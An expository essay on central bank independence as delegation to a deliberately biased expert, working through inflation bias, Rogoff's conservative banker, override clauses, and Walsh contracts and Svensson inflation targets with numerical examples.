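# Central bank independence as delegation to a deliberately biased expert

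## Why governments that control inflation produce too much of it

Central bank independence means that a government gives control of monetary policy (interest rates and the supply of money) to officials whom it cannot simply instruct. New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and several other countries moved towards it from the early 1990s. This is delegation because the officials have the legal power to decide, rather than only to advise.

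The best-known economic argument for an independent central bank is that the public should delegate to a banker who minds inflation more than the public does. Such a banker is a biased expert, meaning an expert whose goals differ from the public's in a known direction. The term does not imply dishonesty or error. The advice seems odd because a society that delegates to gain expertise, and is free to choose who decides, could choose an expert who shares its goals.

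A government that controls inflation can produce too much of it even when it wants exactly what its citizens want. The details of why this happens also matter for whether the case for delegating that control could also justify giving a cautious body binding power over the risks of artificial intelligence.

### The gain from a surprise

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. Expected inflation is the rate people assume when they agree wages and prices for the period ahead. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains that output responds to the gap between the two because employers and workers fix money wages in advance. Suppose they agree on a raise that assumes 2 percent inflation, and prices then rise 4 percent. Firms sell at the higher prices while paying the agreed wages, so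 labour becomes cheaper in real terms. They hire more people, and unemployment is lower until the next round of contracts.

A well-meaning government has reason to want surprise inflation. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) point to income taxes and unemployment compensation, which lead people to work and produce less than would be best for society as a whole. Surprise inflation offsets some of that distortion. It also reduces the real value of government debt. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) put the United States' public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

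Wage-setters can work all this out. If they think the government will push inflation above 2 percent, they ask for more than 2 percent. The government must then deliver the higher inflation merely to keep employment where it was, since anything lower would make labour expensive and put people out of work. Expectations settle only where inflation is already so unpleasant that the government no longer wants to add a surprise on top. Output is then back at its normal level, and inflation is high. Excess inflation is average inflation that arises in this way and buys no extra output. (Economists usually call it "inflation bias".)

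### Time inconsistency

The general form of the argument comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). One of its examples is a flood plain where the best outcome would be for nobody to build. A government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and people who believed the announcement would stay away. But anyone can see that once houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So people build, and the government then provides the dams and levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but people who expect that policy have much less reason to invent.

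These are cases of time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted on it. How much harm this does depends on whether the government can bind itself in advance to a rule, which is called commitment, or chooses afresh each period whatever is best at that point, which is called discretion.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if at every date it is the best choice, taking past decisions as given and assuming that future policymakers will choose in the same way. They find that a consistent policy can leave everyone worse off than a rule would, even though the policymaker in their model considers the whole future. This happens because people act today on what they expect future policy to be, and nothing makes the future policymaker take that earlier effect into account.

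Barro and Gordon added an explicit account of how people form expectations about inflation. People work out the inflation rate that best serves the policymaker's goals, and expect the policymaker to choose it. Economists can then predict how much inflation there will be, instead of only warning that policymakers will be tempted to create it.

### A worked example

A small model is enough to show the result. Let y be output, measured from the level it reaches when nobody is surprised. Let π be inflation and πᵉ expected inflation. Then

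y = π − πᵉ

so output is above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected. The public's loss, which the government wants to make as small as possible, is

π² + λ(y − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation, which grows faster the further inflation is from zero. (Zero stands for the ideal rate; if that rate is 2 percent, π measures the distance from 2.) The second term is the loss from missing the desired level of output, where k is how far above normal that level lies and λ is how much the public cares about output relative to inflation. Setting λ = 1 and k = 1 keeps the arithmetic easy, but these values do not describe any country.

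Under discretion the government takes πᵉ as a fact, because wage contracts already embody it. It chooses π to minimise π² + (π − πᵉ − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2π + 2(π − πᵉ − 1) = 0, or

π = (πᵉ + 1)/2

If people expect zero inflation, the government chooses 1/2, so their expectation is wrong. If they expect 1/2, it chooses 3/4, and if they expect 3/4, it chooses 7/8. The government's choice matches the expectation only when πᵉ = 1, where it chooses π = 1. Since inflation then equals expected inflation, output is zero, and the loss is 1² + (0 − 1)² = 2. For any λ and k, the same steps give π = λk.

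Under commitment, the government chooses inflation before people form their expectations and cannot change it afterward, so people believe the choice. Expected inflation then equals actual inflation, so output is zero whatever the government chooses, and the best choice is π = 0. The loss is 0 + (0 − 1)² = 1. It remains above zero because monetary policy cannot remove the taxes and other distortions behind k.

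Two more cases help explain why the government cannot reduce its loss from 2 to 1 simply by promising low inflation or resolving to deliver it.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People expect zero, and the government surprises them | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Commitment to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discretion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| People expect 1, and the government delivers zero anyway | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

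Surprise inflation gives the lowest loss, so people do not believe a government that merely promises zero inflation. If the government keeps that promise when nobody believed it, it causes a recession and the highest loss in the table. Barro and Gordon are therefore scornful of economists who recommend stable prices under discretion. They compare this to advising a firm to get more output from the same inputs.

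The government in this example has the same loss function as the public, knows exactly how the economy works and makes no mistakes. The difference between a loss of 1 and a loss of 2 comes entirely from whether it chooses inflation before or after people commit to wages. Kydland and Prescott likewise write that the case for rules is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

A government that cares more about employment gets higher inflation and no more jobs, a result the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls striking. If λ rises to 2, for example, inflation under discretion rises to 2 while output stays at zero. This hints at why someone with a lower λ than the public's might do better at setting monetary policy.

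Governments can produce too much inflation even when people seem to agree on everything. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies two necessary conditions. People's present decisions must depend on what they expect the government to do, and those decisions must affect others in ways that nobody takes into account. Everyone would gain if everyone could be fooled into low wage settlements, but each wage-setter has a private reason not to be fooled. Stokey notes that households in these models have symmetric interests but are not a team, so their interests are less aligned than they seem.

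### How far to trust the model

The model shows that excess inflation can arise without error, though not that any given episode was free of error. The Royal Swedish Academy credits the argument with explaining why so many countries seemed stuck with high inflation in the 1970s while their governments kept saying they would bring it down. Stokey is less sure. She suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests, and offers the inflation of the 1970s as a possible case of well-intentioned but misguided policy. If governments inflated because they misunderstood the economy, better economics might have been enough to solve the problem without a biased expert.

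The claim that excess inflation doesn't affect output is also a simplification. In *Changing Central Bank Pressures and Inflation*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) use a model in which firms change their prices at different times, so steady inflation makes the prices of similar goods diverge and misallocates resources. Lower inflation reduces this misallocation but also raises firms' markups, which lowers output. They find that the first effect is larger around 2 percent inflation. Excess inflation would then reduce output rather than leave it unchanged, which makes discretion look somewhat worse than in the example. They also doubt that central banks have solved the commitment problem as thoroughly as most economists assume.

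### Reputation and fixed rules

A government may be able to earn people's trust without any legal change. In their companion paper, Barro and Gordon suppose that people believe the government's announced inflation rate if it delivered the rate they expected last period. If it didn't, they expect the discretionary rate for one period. In the worked example, a government trusted to deliver zero inflation can cut its loss from 1 to 1/2 by creating surprise inflation, but its loss in the next period is then 2 instead of 1. It therefore keeps its word if it gives next period's losses at least half the weight of this period's.

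Barro and Gordon's own version is less favourable, because they assume a benefit from surprises that does not shrink as output rises. The gain from cheating on zero inflation is then as large as the later penalty, so a government that discounts the future at all will cheat. The lowest inflation that reputation can sustain is a fraction (1 − q)/(1 + q) of the discretionary rate, where q is the weight on the next period. With q at 0.9 that is about a twentieth, and with q at 0.5 it is a third. A war or another emergency that makes the present more pressing lowers q and so raises inflation.

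Relying on reputation has deeper problems. If everyone knows when the game ends, the government has no reason to protect its reputation in the last period, so people will not trust it then. It therefore has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. People may also be unable to tell whether high inflation came from policy or from bad luck. Finally, the length of the punishment is arbitrary. Other lengths support other outcomes, and the theory gives no way to tell which one a society will settle on. Barro and Gordon concede that reputation is a "fragile" approximation to an enforced rule, but observe that it seems to work tolerably well in some areas of life.

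A fixed rule changes the order of moves by committing the government to a policy before people agree on wages. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, too late to exploit wages already agreed. They wanted the rules to be simple so that everyone could see when one was broken. In the example above, a law requiring zero inflation works perfectly and reduces the loss to 1.

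But the example leaves out supply shocks, which are unforeseen events, such as a jump in the price of oil, that move output and that policy can partly offset. The ideal rule would have to specify in advance how policy should respond to each one. Kenneth Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in 1986, explains why no legislature can write such a rule. The drafters would have to imagine every kind of shock and guess the right response to events that have seldom or never happened. Rogoff remarks that economists in 1960 knew much less about how to handle an oil shock than they did 25 years later. Even an exception for wartime raises awkward questions about what counts as a war and what should happen to the money supply afterwards.

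A vague emergency clause is easy to abuse. With a long and exact clause, if only the government finds it worthwhile to follow all the relevant information, nobody else can tell whether it is obeying the law. A simple rule avoids these problems, but it may let output vary so much that the country would have been better off with discretion and its excess inflation.

A society that wants low inflation and some response to shocks has to leave the response to somebody's judgement, and economists disagree about whose. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposes appointing a conservative central banker, one who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to output, than the public does. Others would appoint an official who shares the public's goals and use an inflation target or an incentive contract to correct the temptation to inflate. In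 *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) favour leaving a decision with elected politicians where time inconsistency is not at issue, where the public's wishes may change, or where a good policy has to compensate the people it hurts.

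## The case for a central banker more averse to inflation than the public

Rogoff's 1985 proposal keeps discretion but changes who exercises it. The government appoints a conservative central banker and gives that person legal control of the money supply. Wage-setters expect low inflation, even though the banker makes no promises and follows no rule, because they know the banker will still dislike inflation after they have signed their contracts.

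The government first appoints the banker, and employers and workers then agree on wages. A supply shock follows, and the banker chooses inflation after seeing it. The government therefore only has to commit to leaving the banker alone until the wage contracts run out, which is a much weaker commitment than a constitutional rule requires. In his 1986 paper on social institutions, Rogoff argues that a series of such short commitments can be quite useful if surprise inflation has only short-lived effects. Even a central bank whose charter the legislature can revoke may help, if revoking it takes time.

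Rogoff's original is a model of wage contracts. The version below is a textbook simplification that puts the shock directly into the output equation, much as Obstfeld does in *Issues in Monetary Policy*. The underlying problem also appears in richer models. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues find in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* that lack of commitment causes a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

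### Adding shocks to the example

Output now depends on luck as well as on surprise inflation:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here ε is the supply shock, which averages zero and has variance σ². A jump in the price of oil is a negative ε. The public's loss is still π² + λ(y − k)². The banker minimises π² + λ_B(y − k)², where λ_B is the banker's weight on output. A conservative banker has a λ_B below λ.

The banker takes πᵉ as given. Setting the derivative of the banker's loss to zero gives

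π = λ_B(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ_B)

Wage-setters know this formula. They expect its average value, and because the shock averages zero, the only expectation that proves right on average is πᵉ = λ_B·k. Putting that back into the two equations gives

π = λ_B·k − λ_B·ε/(1 + λ_B)

y = ε/(1 + λ_B)

Average inflation is λ_B·k, so a banker with half the public's weight on output produces half the excess inflation. Average output is zero whoever is in charge, but the banker's preferences affect how output responds to shocks. After a shock of −4, a banker with λ_B = 1 lets inflation rise by 2 above its average, and output falls by 2. A banker with λ_B = 0 does not respond, and output falls by the full 4.

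Squaring these expressions and averaging over shocks gives the public's expected loss:

λ_B²k² + λk² + σ²(λ_B² + λ)/(1 + λ_B)²

The first term is the loss from excess inflation. The second is the loss from the distortions behind k, which no banker can change. The third is the loss from shocks, which includes both the swings in output and the swings in inflation that the banker creates to dampen those output swings. The first and third terms correspond to the two parts of the subtitle Rogoff gave a 1983 draft of his paper, "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs".

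### How conservative the banker should be

With λ = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 4, three possible appointees compare as follows.

| Appointee | Excess inflation | Loss from excess inflation | Loss from distortions | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's weight (λ_B = 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Best conservative (λ_B about 0.53) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 2.19 | 3.47 |
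| Cares only about inflation (λ_B = 0) | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The public does better with a central banker somewhat more averse to inflation than with one who shares its goals exactly, but it does worst with one who cares only about inflation. Such a banker behaves just like a law requiring zero inflation, which worked perfectly in the example without shocks but gives a loss of 5.00 when shocks are included. An ideal rule that specified the right response to every shock would give a loss of 3.00. The best conservative banker closes a little more than half of the gap between discretion and that ideal.

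In this model, the public always gains from some bias in the banker, by what economists call an envelope argument. A banker with the public's own weight handles shocks exactly as the public would wish, so the loss from shocks is at its minimum. The loss curve is flat there, so a slightly lower weight barely raises the loss from shocks, while it cuts excess inflation roughly in proportion to the change. Lowering λ_B from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss from excess inflation by 0.19 and raises the loss from shocks by less than 0.01.

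Further reductions in λ_B are less worthwhile. Going from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the loss from excess inflation by 0.11 and increases the loss from shocks by about 0.10. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the inflation loss by 0.09 and increases the shock loss by about 0.15. At the other end, raising λ_B from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the inflation loss but reduces the shock loss by about 0.66.

The best λ_B is where the saving and the cost of a further small step are equal:

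λ_B·k² = σ²(λ − λ_B)/(1 + λ_B)³

The left side rises with λ_B, from zero at λ_B = 0 to a positive value at λ_B = λ. The right side falls from a positive value to zero over the same range, so the two are equal at exactly one point, strictly between 0 and λ. Rogoff states the same result in terms of inflation, with the ideal banker placing a "large, but finite" weight on stabilising it.

How far the banker should differ from the public depends heavily on how large the shocks are. If σ² is 0.25 instead of 4, the best λ_B falls to about 0.14. The expected loss is then 1.22, against 1.25 for a banker who cares only about inflation and 2.13 for one who shares the public's weight, so almost any strict banker will do when shocks are small. If σ² is 25, the best λ_B rises to about 0.81, and choosing that banker over one who shares the public's weight reduces the expected loss only from 14.50 to 14.29.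 A banker who cares only about inflation raises it to 26. With λ and k both equal to 1, such a banker is worse than one who shares the public's weight whenever σ² is above 2.

A government does not know these quantities precisely, so it may misjudge how strict a banker to appoint. With σ² back at 4, it has considerable room for error, because any λ_B between about 0.18 and 1 gives a better result than the public's own weight. Appointing someone far too strict is the more serious mistake, since it can leave the government worse off than if it had appointed someone who shares the public's weight, whereas appointing someone too mild only loses some of the possible gain.

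In his 1986 paper Rogoff gives the example of a country that must prepare for war and needs inflation to reduce the real value of its debt. A banker who cares only about inflation would refuse, perhaps doing the country great harm. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) also cites Milton Friedman's proposal to have the United States constitution fix the growth rate of the money supply. Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money extremely unstable, and a central bank bound by his rule could not have responded.

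The conservative banker was only "one illustrative example" in the 1985 paper, according to the same retrospective. Most of the analysis concerned officials with some incentive to hit a target for inflation, the money supply, total spending or interest rates. The same trade-off applies to those incentives, so society should make the official care about the target, but not only about the target.

Rogoff notes that a different bias, unusual patience, may also help if reputation is what holds inflation down. A patient banker cares more about future periods and so has more to lose by creating surprise inflation today. Long terms of office may have a similar effect on an official of ordinary patience.

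### Why the government complains and reappoints

Suppose the best conservative banker is in office and no shock arrives. People expected inflation of 0.53, and the banker delivers it. With wages already fixed, the government now sincerely wants the banker to loosen policy and let inflation rise to about 0.77, which would raise output by about 0.24 and reduce the public's loss by 0.11.

Rogoff predicts this behaviour. He writes that Congress may complain that the banker sets interest rates too high, yet it will reappoint the same person. Congress chooses the banker for the next period before wage-setters sign their contracts, so its choice affects the inflation they expect. In the example, an appointee who agreed with Congress would bring an expected loss of 4.00 instead of 3.47. Such complaints are therefore no evidence that the appointment was a mistake. The government wants more inflation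 than the banker delivers whenever the shock is below 1.53. If shocks follow a bell curve, this happens more than three-quarters of the time.

The argument works only if the government does not interfere with the central banker, and some doubted that it could do this. Rogoff recalls in his 2021 retrospective that the paper was difficult to publish. Referees called an independent central bank a veil that the government could remove whenever convenient, and thought the government would soon overrule any banker who defied it.

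Rogoff replied in 1986 that legislatures are slow. Reversing a central bank takes committee hearings and debate, and the moment for a surprise may have passed before they end. He admitted that this reply needs disagreement among legislators, which the simple model lacks. If they all wanted the reversal, none would use their right to delay it. Some must represent people who would lose from surprise inflation, such as creditors, and be willing to stall for them. The running example has a single public with a single loss function, so it cannot explain the delay.

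Obstfeld asks whether politicians might also "somehow pressure or bribe" a conservative central banker. He invites students to picture Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, sitting beside Hillary Clinton at her husband's State of the Union address, and to wonder why Greenspan later endorsed George W. Bush's tax cuts.

### An override for extreme shocks

A banker who is strict enough to keep expected inflation low will do too little about a very large shock. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* deals with this by letting the government keep the option to dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty, which might be a public row or a loss of trust in its other commitments. In the running example, an override, a legal power to set aside the banker's decision, works the same way.

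Suppose the government incurs a penalty of 1 for overriding the banker, in the same units as the public's loss. Hold expected inflation at 0.53 and keep the banker with λ_B = 0.53. When there is no shock, overriding gains the government about 0.11, as above, so it complains but does nothing. When the shock is −4, the banker, left alone, would choose inflation of about 1.92, and output would fall by 2.61. The government would prefer inflation of about 2.77, with output falling by 1.77. It would override the banker because the gain of about 1.44 exceeds the penalty.

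The banker can foresee this. An override would bring inflation of 2.77, so the banker does better to raise inflation voluntarily from 1.92 to about 2.06, just enough that the government no longer finds overriding worthwhile. At that point the government would gain exactly 1 by overriding, which only offsets the penalty for doing so. The power to override has then changed policy without being used, so an absence of overrides in a country's records does not show that the power has no effect or that the banker is free of the government.

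In the example, the threat starts to matter when a shock is worse than about −3.1 or more favourable than about 6.1. The favourable threshold is further from zero because the government usually wants more inflation than the banker, and only a very strong boom makes it want much less. Between these points the banker sets policy as they please. Beyond them the banker keeps policy a fixed distance from what the government wants, so policy responds to any further worsening just as strongly as the government would like.

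The calculation held expected inflation fixed, but wage-setters can foresee the banker's concessions too. Since these mostly raise inflation, expected inflation rises by roughly 0.01 if shocks follow a bell curve. That offsets most of the benefit, so on these numbers the override lowers the public's expected loss by less than 0.01. It would help more where extreme shocks are more common than a bell curve implies, since the harm from a rigid response grows with the square of the shock.

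The override also stays unused only if both sides see the same shock and agree on how damaging an override would be. A government that can dismiss the banker with little damage gets its own way in nearly every period, and the country's loss is again close to 4.00. In *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, Halac and Yared study a central bank under political pressure that others cannot observe. In their model, extreme pressure can push the bank from a low-inflation regime into a high-inflation one for a while. The switch actually happens, and the threat of it helps keep inflation low the rest of the time.

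Rogoff came to think that central banks can be too slow to use an escape clause, a provision for departing from the usual policy after a shock above a specified size. In his retrospective, he writes that their failure to activate one quickly in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer. He blames a dogmatic attachment to inflation targets for leaving too little flexibility. If he is right, the threat of intervention did not produce the concession that Lohmann's argument predicts.

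### When nobody is sure what the appointee wants

Everything so far assumes that the government and wage-setters know λ_B. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected in 1985 that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences, so a government cannot put the scheme into practice. Rogoff replied that the government needs only to divide candidates into pools whose preferences differ on average, then choose from the right pool. It can judge candidates by their choice of career, their past statements and whether their friends are bankers, much as voters judge politicians.

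The running example partly supports this reply. Suppose half the candidates in a pool have λ_B = 1/4, half share the public's weight of 1, and nobody can tell them apart. Wage-setters then expect inflation of about 0.54, and the public's expected loss is 3.76. That is higher than the 3.47 from a banker known to be the best conservative, but lower than the 4.00 from one known to share the public's weight. Once wages are set, the public does better if the appointee turns out to be the milder type (a loss of 3.18) than the stricter one (4.33). But if wage-setters had known they were getting the milder type, the loss would have been 4.00.

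The reply fails if candidates' preferences vary too much. Suppose the government draws from a pool in which half the candidates have λ_B = 1/3 and half have λ_B = 3. Expected inflation is 1, the same as under a banker who shares the public's weight. But policy is sometimes much too strict and sometimes much too loose, and the expected loss is 5.00, so the government would do better to keep the decision itself.

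Muscatelli (1998), in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets under Uncertainty*, reaches the same conclusion for bankers chosen at random who also have an incentive contract or an inflation target. Carl Walsh and Lars Svensson proposed these devices for officials who share the public's goals. Muscatelli suggests that his conclusion may explain why independence appeals most to countries that already agree on how harmful inflation is, since a candidate drawn from such a population is unlikely to hold extreme views. He also finds that a government able to draw from a more conservative group should do so, even with the contract or target in place. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, likewise find that a conservative can still be useful alongside these devices, because wage-setters learn something about the shock before they sign wage contracts.

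Beetsma and Jensen (1998) are more doubtful about delegation. They find that uncertainty about the banker's preferences makes the economy more variable when shocks hit, and that this may outweigh the advantages of delegation. A committee might reduce the problem, since the preferences of strict and lenient members partly offset each other.

Uncertainty also affects how much power a biased appointee should have. Economists have usually treated independence and conservatism as substitutes, so that a government that interferes more can compensate by appointing a stricter banker. Hefeker and Zimmer (2011), in *Central Bank Independence and Conservatism under Uncertainty*, model policy as a compromise between the banker's wishes and the government's, with greater independence giving the banker more say. They find that when the public is very unsure what level of output the banker is aiming for,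 more independence can instead call for a more conservative banker, because someone who concentrates on inflation has less reason to act on a mistaken or eccentric view of output. Their model has no excess inflation, so this reason for conservatism is separate from Rogoff's.

Rogoff himself discusses a weakness in the signals he relies on. A candidate who wants the job has a reason to sound strict, and a lenient banker already in office has a reason to act strict for a time, since expected inflation will rise once people find out. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, surveys models of this kind. In some of them, a truly strict banker can prove it by temporarily pushing inflation lower than a lenient one would be willing to. This hurts the public, because unexpectedly low inflation reduces output. Small changes in what the public believes about the possible types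 of banker can also significantly change the models' conclusions.

People keep learning about the banker after the appointment. In Bocola, Dovis and colleagues' *Monetary policy without an anchor*, households and firms do not fully know the central bank's objective and infer it from its decisions. The bank's response to one shock therefore also affects what they expect after the next. This gives a banker some reason to be stricter than the current shock alone would justify.

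Some evidence suggests that the public notices which officials are strict on inflation. Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's Bundesbank and a well-known opponent of loose policy on the European Central Bank's Governing Council, unexpectedly announced his resignation in 2021. Tillmann and Grebe (2026), in *Inflation Expectations and a Conservative Central Banker*, treat the announcement as a natural experiment, and their survey data suggest that it strongly increased individuals' uncertainty about inflation. The size of the effect is surprising because he held only one seat on a large council. But Rogoff's argument is about how much inflation people expect, not how uncertain they are about it.

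## The case for a target or a contract instead of a biased appointee

The best conservative central banker in Rogoff's model still produces some excess inflation and responds too little to shocks. In the running example, the public's expected loss is 3.47, compared with 3.00 under an ideal rule. Carl Walsh and Lars Svensson proposed to close this gap by appointing someone who weighs inflation and output as the public does, and using a penalty or an instruction to remove the temptation to inflate.

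### A penalty for each point of inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treats the government as an employer that can tie a central banker's rewards to the inflation rate that results. Suppose the official minimises the public's loss plus a penalty of t for every point of inflation:

π² + λ(y − k)² + tπ

The official takes πᵉ as given, so setting the derivative to zero gives

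π = (λ(πᵉ + k − ε) − t/2)/(1 + λ)

Wage-setters expect the average of this, which is πᵉ = λk − t/2. A penalty of t = 2λk therefore brings expected inflation to zero and leaves

π = −λε/(1 + λ)

y = ε/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 and k = 1, the penalty is 2 per point. Inflation and output respond to shocks as they would under an official with the public's weight and no contract. The contract removes only the constant 1 point of excess inflation. The public still loses 1.00 from the distortions behind k and 2.00 from shocks, so its total loss is 3.00, the same as under full commitment.

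When inflation and expected inflation are both zero and there is no shock, a small inflation surprise reduces the public's loss at a rate of 2λk per point. This is the size of the temptation to inflate, and the penalty of 2λk per point cancels it. Because the penalty per point is the same whatever the shock, it lowers inflation equally in good times and bad. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, compare it to a corrective tax, the kind economists recommend for pollution.

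Such a contract also avoids Rogoff's objection to detailed rules, because the penalty depends only on a published inflation figure, not on which shock occurred. Walsh finds that the contract still works when the central bank has private information.

A contract still requires an official who puts the right weights on inflation and output. Someone who cares only about inflation and faces a penalty of 2 would hold inflation at −1 through every shock. The public's expected loss would be 6.00, compared with 5.00 under the same person without a contract. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh therefore gives only qualified support to laws that make price stability a central bank's sole objective. The contract is supposed to marginally adjust what the official cares about, and the official must still care about output.

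Candel-Sánchez and Campoy-Miñarro (2004) argued that a government which counts the cost of the contract would choose a penalty only two-thirds as large as Walsh's, leaving a third of the excess inflation. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, reply that this assumes the government can force the contract on the banker. If the banker has to be willing to accept it, the government must offer enough fixed pay to make up for the expected penalties, and the full penalty is best again. They add that someone who takes the job for its prestige or for later earnings has no reason to respond to the contract. They intend this as a criticism of imposed contracts, but the concern applies to any contract for a job that people want mainly for its prestige.

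### A target below the rate the public wants

Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, suggests that a low inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's contract and be easier to put into practice. The full argument is in Svensson (1995), *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The government sets the target at the socially best rate minus the excess inflation that discretion would produce. In the running example that means a target of −1, so the official minimises

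(π + 1)² + (y − 1)²

Multiplying out the first term gives π² + 2π + 1. The π² is the public's inflation term, the 2π is Walsh's penalty of 2 per point of inflation, and the 1 is a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The official therefore behaves exactly as under the contract, and the expected loss is again 3.00.

If the best inflation rate is 2 percent, the government tells the official to aim for 1 percent. Wage-setters expect 2 percent, and inflation averages 2 percent. The official misses the target year after year, and the scheme works only because everyone expects this. Svensson accepts that inflation may exceed such targets on average and that the targets may not be fully credible.

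An official who wants 1 percent inflation when the public wants 2 is still a biased expert. Svensson calls such a central bank "conservative" about its target, whereas Rogoff's bank is conservative in the weight it puts on inflation. Walsh's official may privately share the public's goals but acts on a different loss function at work. Both proposals move the bias to where it does not interfere with the response to shocks.

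Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, find that when the government is unsure of the official's preferences, the best contract does strictly better than the best target, and a combination of the two does better still. This is probably because a target influences officials only as much as they mind missing it, whereas a fixed penalty is equally severe for strict and lenient officials.

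### Who makes the government keep the contract

The economist Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that if a government cannot bind itself to low inflation, the government and its central bank cannot do so together either. In his view, contracts "merely relocate" the problem. A government that would welcome surprise inflation has little desire to punish the official who creates it, and an official who expects the government to waive the penalty will ignore it.

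This objection also applies to Rogoff's proposal, and his referees had already raised it. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, argues that delegating to any appointee whose incentives differ from the government's does not solve the credibility problem if the government can appoint and replace people freely and without loss to itself. The two approaches still differ in practice, because a conservative banker's own tastes hold inflation down without further action by the government, while a contract may require the government to impose a penalty it would rather waive.

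The contract and the conservative also differ in how much the government could gain by overriding them, and this difference partly favours the contract. Suppose, in the running example, that there is no shock and the contract is holding inflation at zero. The government would prefer inflation of 1/2, which would reduce the public's loss by 0.5. Overriding the best conservative would reduce it by only 0.11, so the contract needs stronger protection in ordinary times. But the gain from overriding the contract stays at 0.5 after every shock, because Walsh's official responds to shocks just as the government would, whereas a conservative's disagreement with the government grows as shocks get larger. If the government would lose more than 0.5 by the act of overriding the contract, it has no reason to intervene even in a crisis.

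The usual reply to McCallum is that institutions are harder to change than policies. Walsh mentions legislation, supermajority requirements and the obligation to announce any change publicly. He also suggests a contract that fires the banker if inflation goes above a critical rate. The threat is credible because the government, though it may be glad that the banker inflated, wants low inflation in the next period and can easily find a replacement. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, describe how political institutions can prevent a contract from being rewritten, slow the rewriting or reduce the gain from it.

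Economists disagree about how much such obstacles achieve. Jensen finds that a cost of replacing the banker improves outcomes that fall short of the ideal but makes the ideal policy less credible. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, a reply to McCallum, reaches a more favourable result. In its model, such costs allow some economies that discount the future heavily to sustain zero inflation, which they could not do without delegation.

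McCallum's argument is strongest where the best policy never changes. A government able to protect a contract could then protect a law requiring zero inflation instead, and it would not need the official. With shocks, such a law gives an expected loss of 5.00. The right penalty in the simple model is always 2, even though the right inflation rate changes with every shock, and a single number is easier to entrench in law than a response to unforeseen events. So delegation can still help, even though it depends on the same political obstacles that would protect a rule.

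### When the temptation varies

A fixed penalty works perfectly only if the central banker's temptation to inflate is also fixed. Herrendorf and Lockwood consider what happens when wage-setters learn something about the supply shock before they sign their contracts. If they know that expensive oil will reduce output, they also know that the central banker will be more tempted than usual to push it back up, so they expect more inflation. Inflation then rises without any benefit to output. When the news is good, inflation falls below zero, again without any benefit to output.

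Suppose the shock has a part that wage-setters know in advance, with variance 1, and a surprise part with variance 3, so the total variance is still 4. The contract's terms cannot depend on the part they know. The expected losses are then as follows.

| Arrangement | Wage-setters know nothing of the shock | Wage-setters know part of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Public's weight, no contract | 4.00 | 5.50 |
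| Best conservative, no contract | 3.47 | 4.09 |
| Public's weight, with contract | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Best weight, with contract | 3.00 | 3.92 |
| Ideal rule | 3.00 | 3.50 |

A contract works best with an official who shares the public's weight if wage-setters know nothing of the shock, and with one whose weight, λ_B, is about 0.48 if they know part of it. The contract removes average excess inflation, and the official's conservatism reduces the useless swings in inflation around that average. With these numbers, Rogoff's banker without a contract does better than an unbiased official with one.

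The equation for the best λ_B is the same as in Rogoff's case, except that the variance of the known part of the shock replaces k² and the variance of the surprise replaces σ². So the case for conservatism now depends only on how much the temptation varies in ways that the contract cannot adjust for, not on its average size. If the penalty could change with everything that wage-setters know, an unbiased official would again achieve the ideal.

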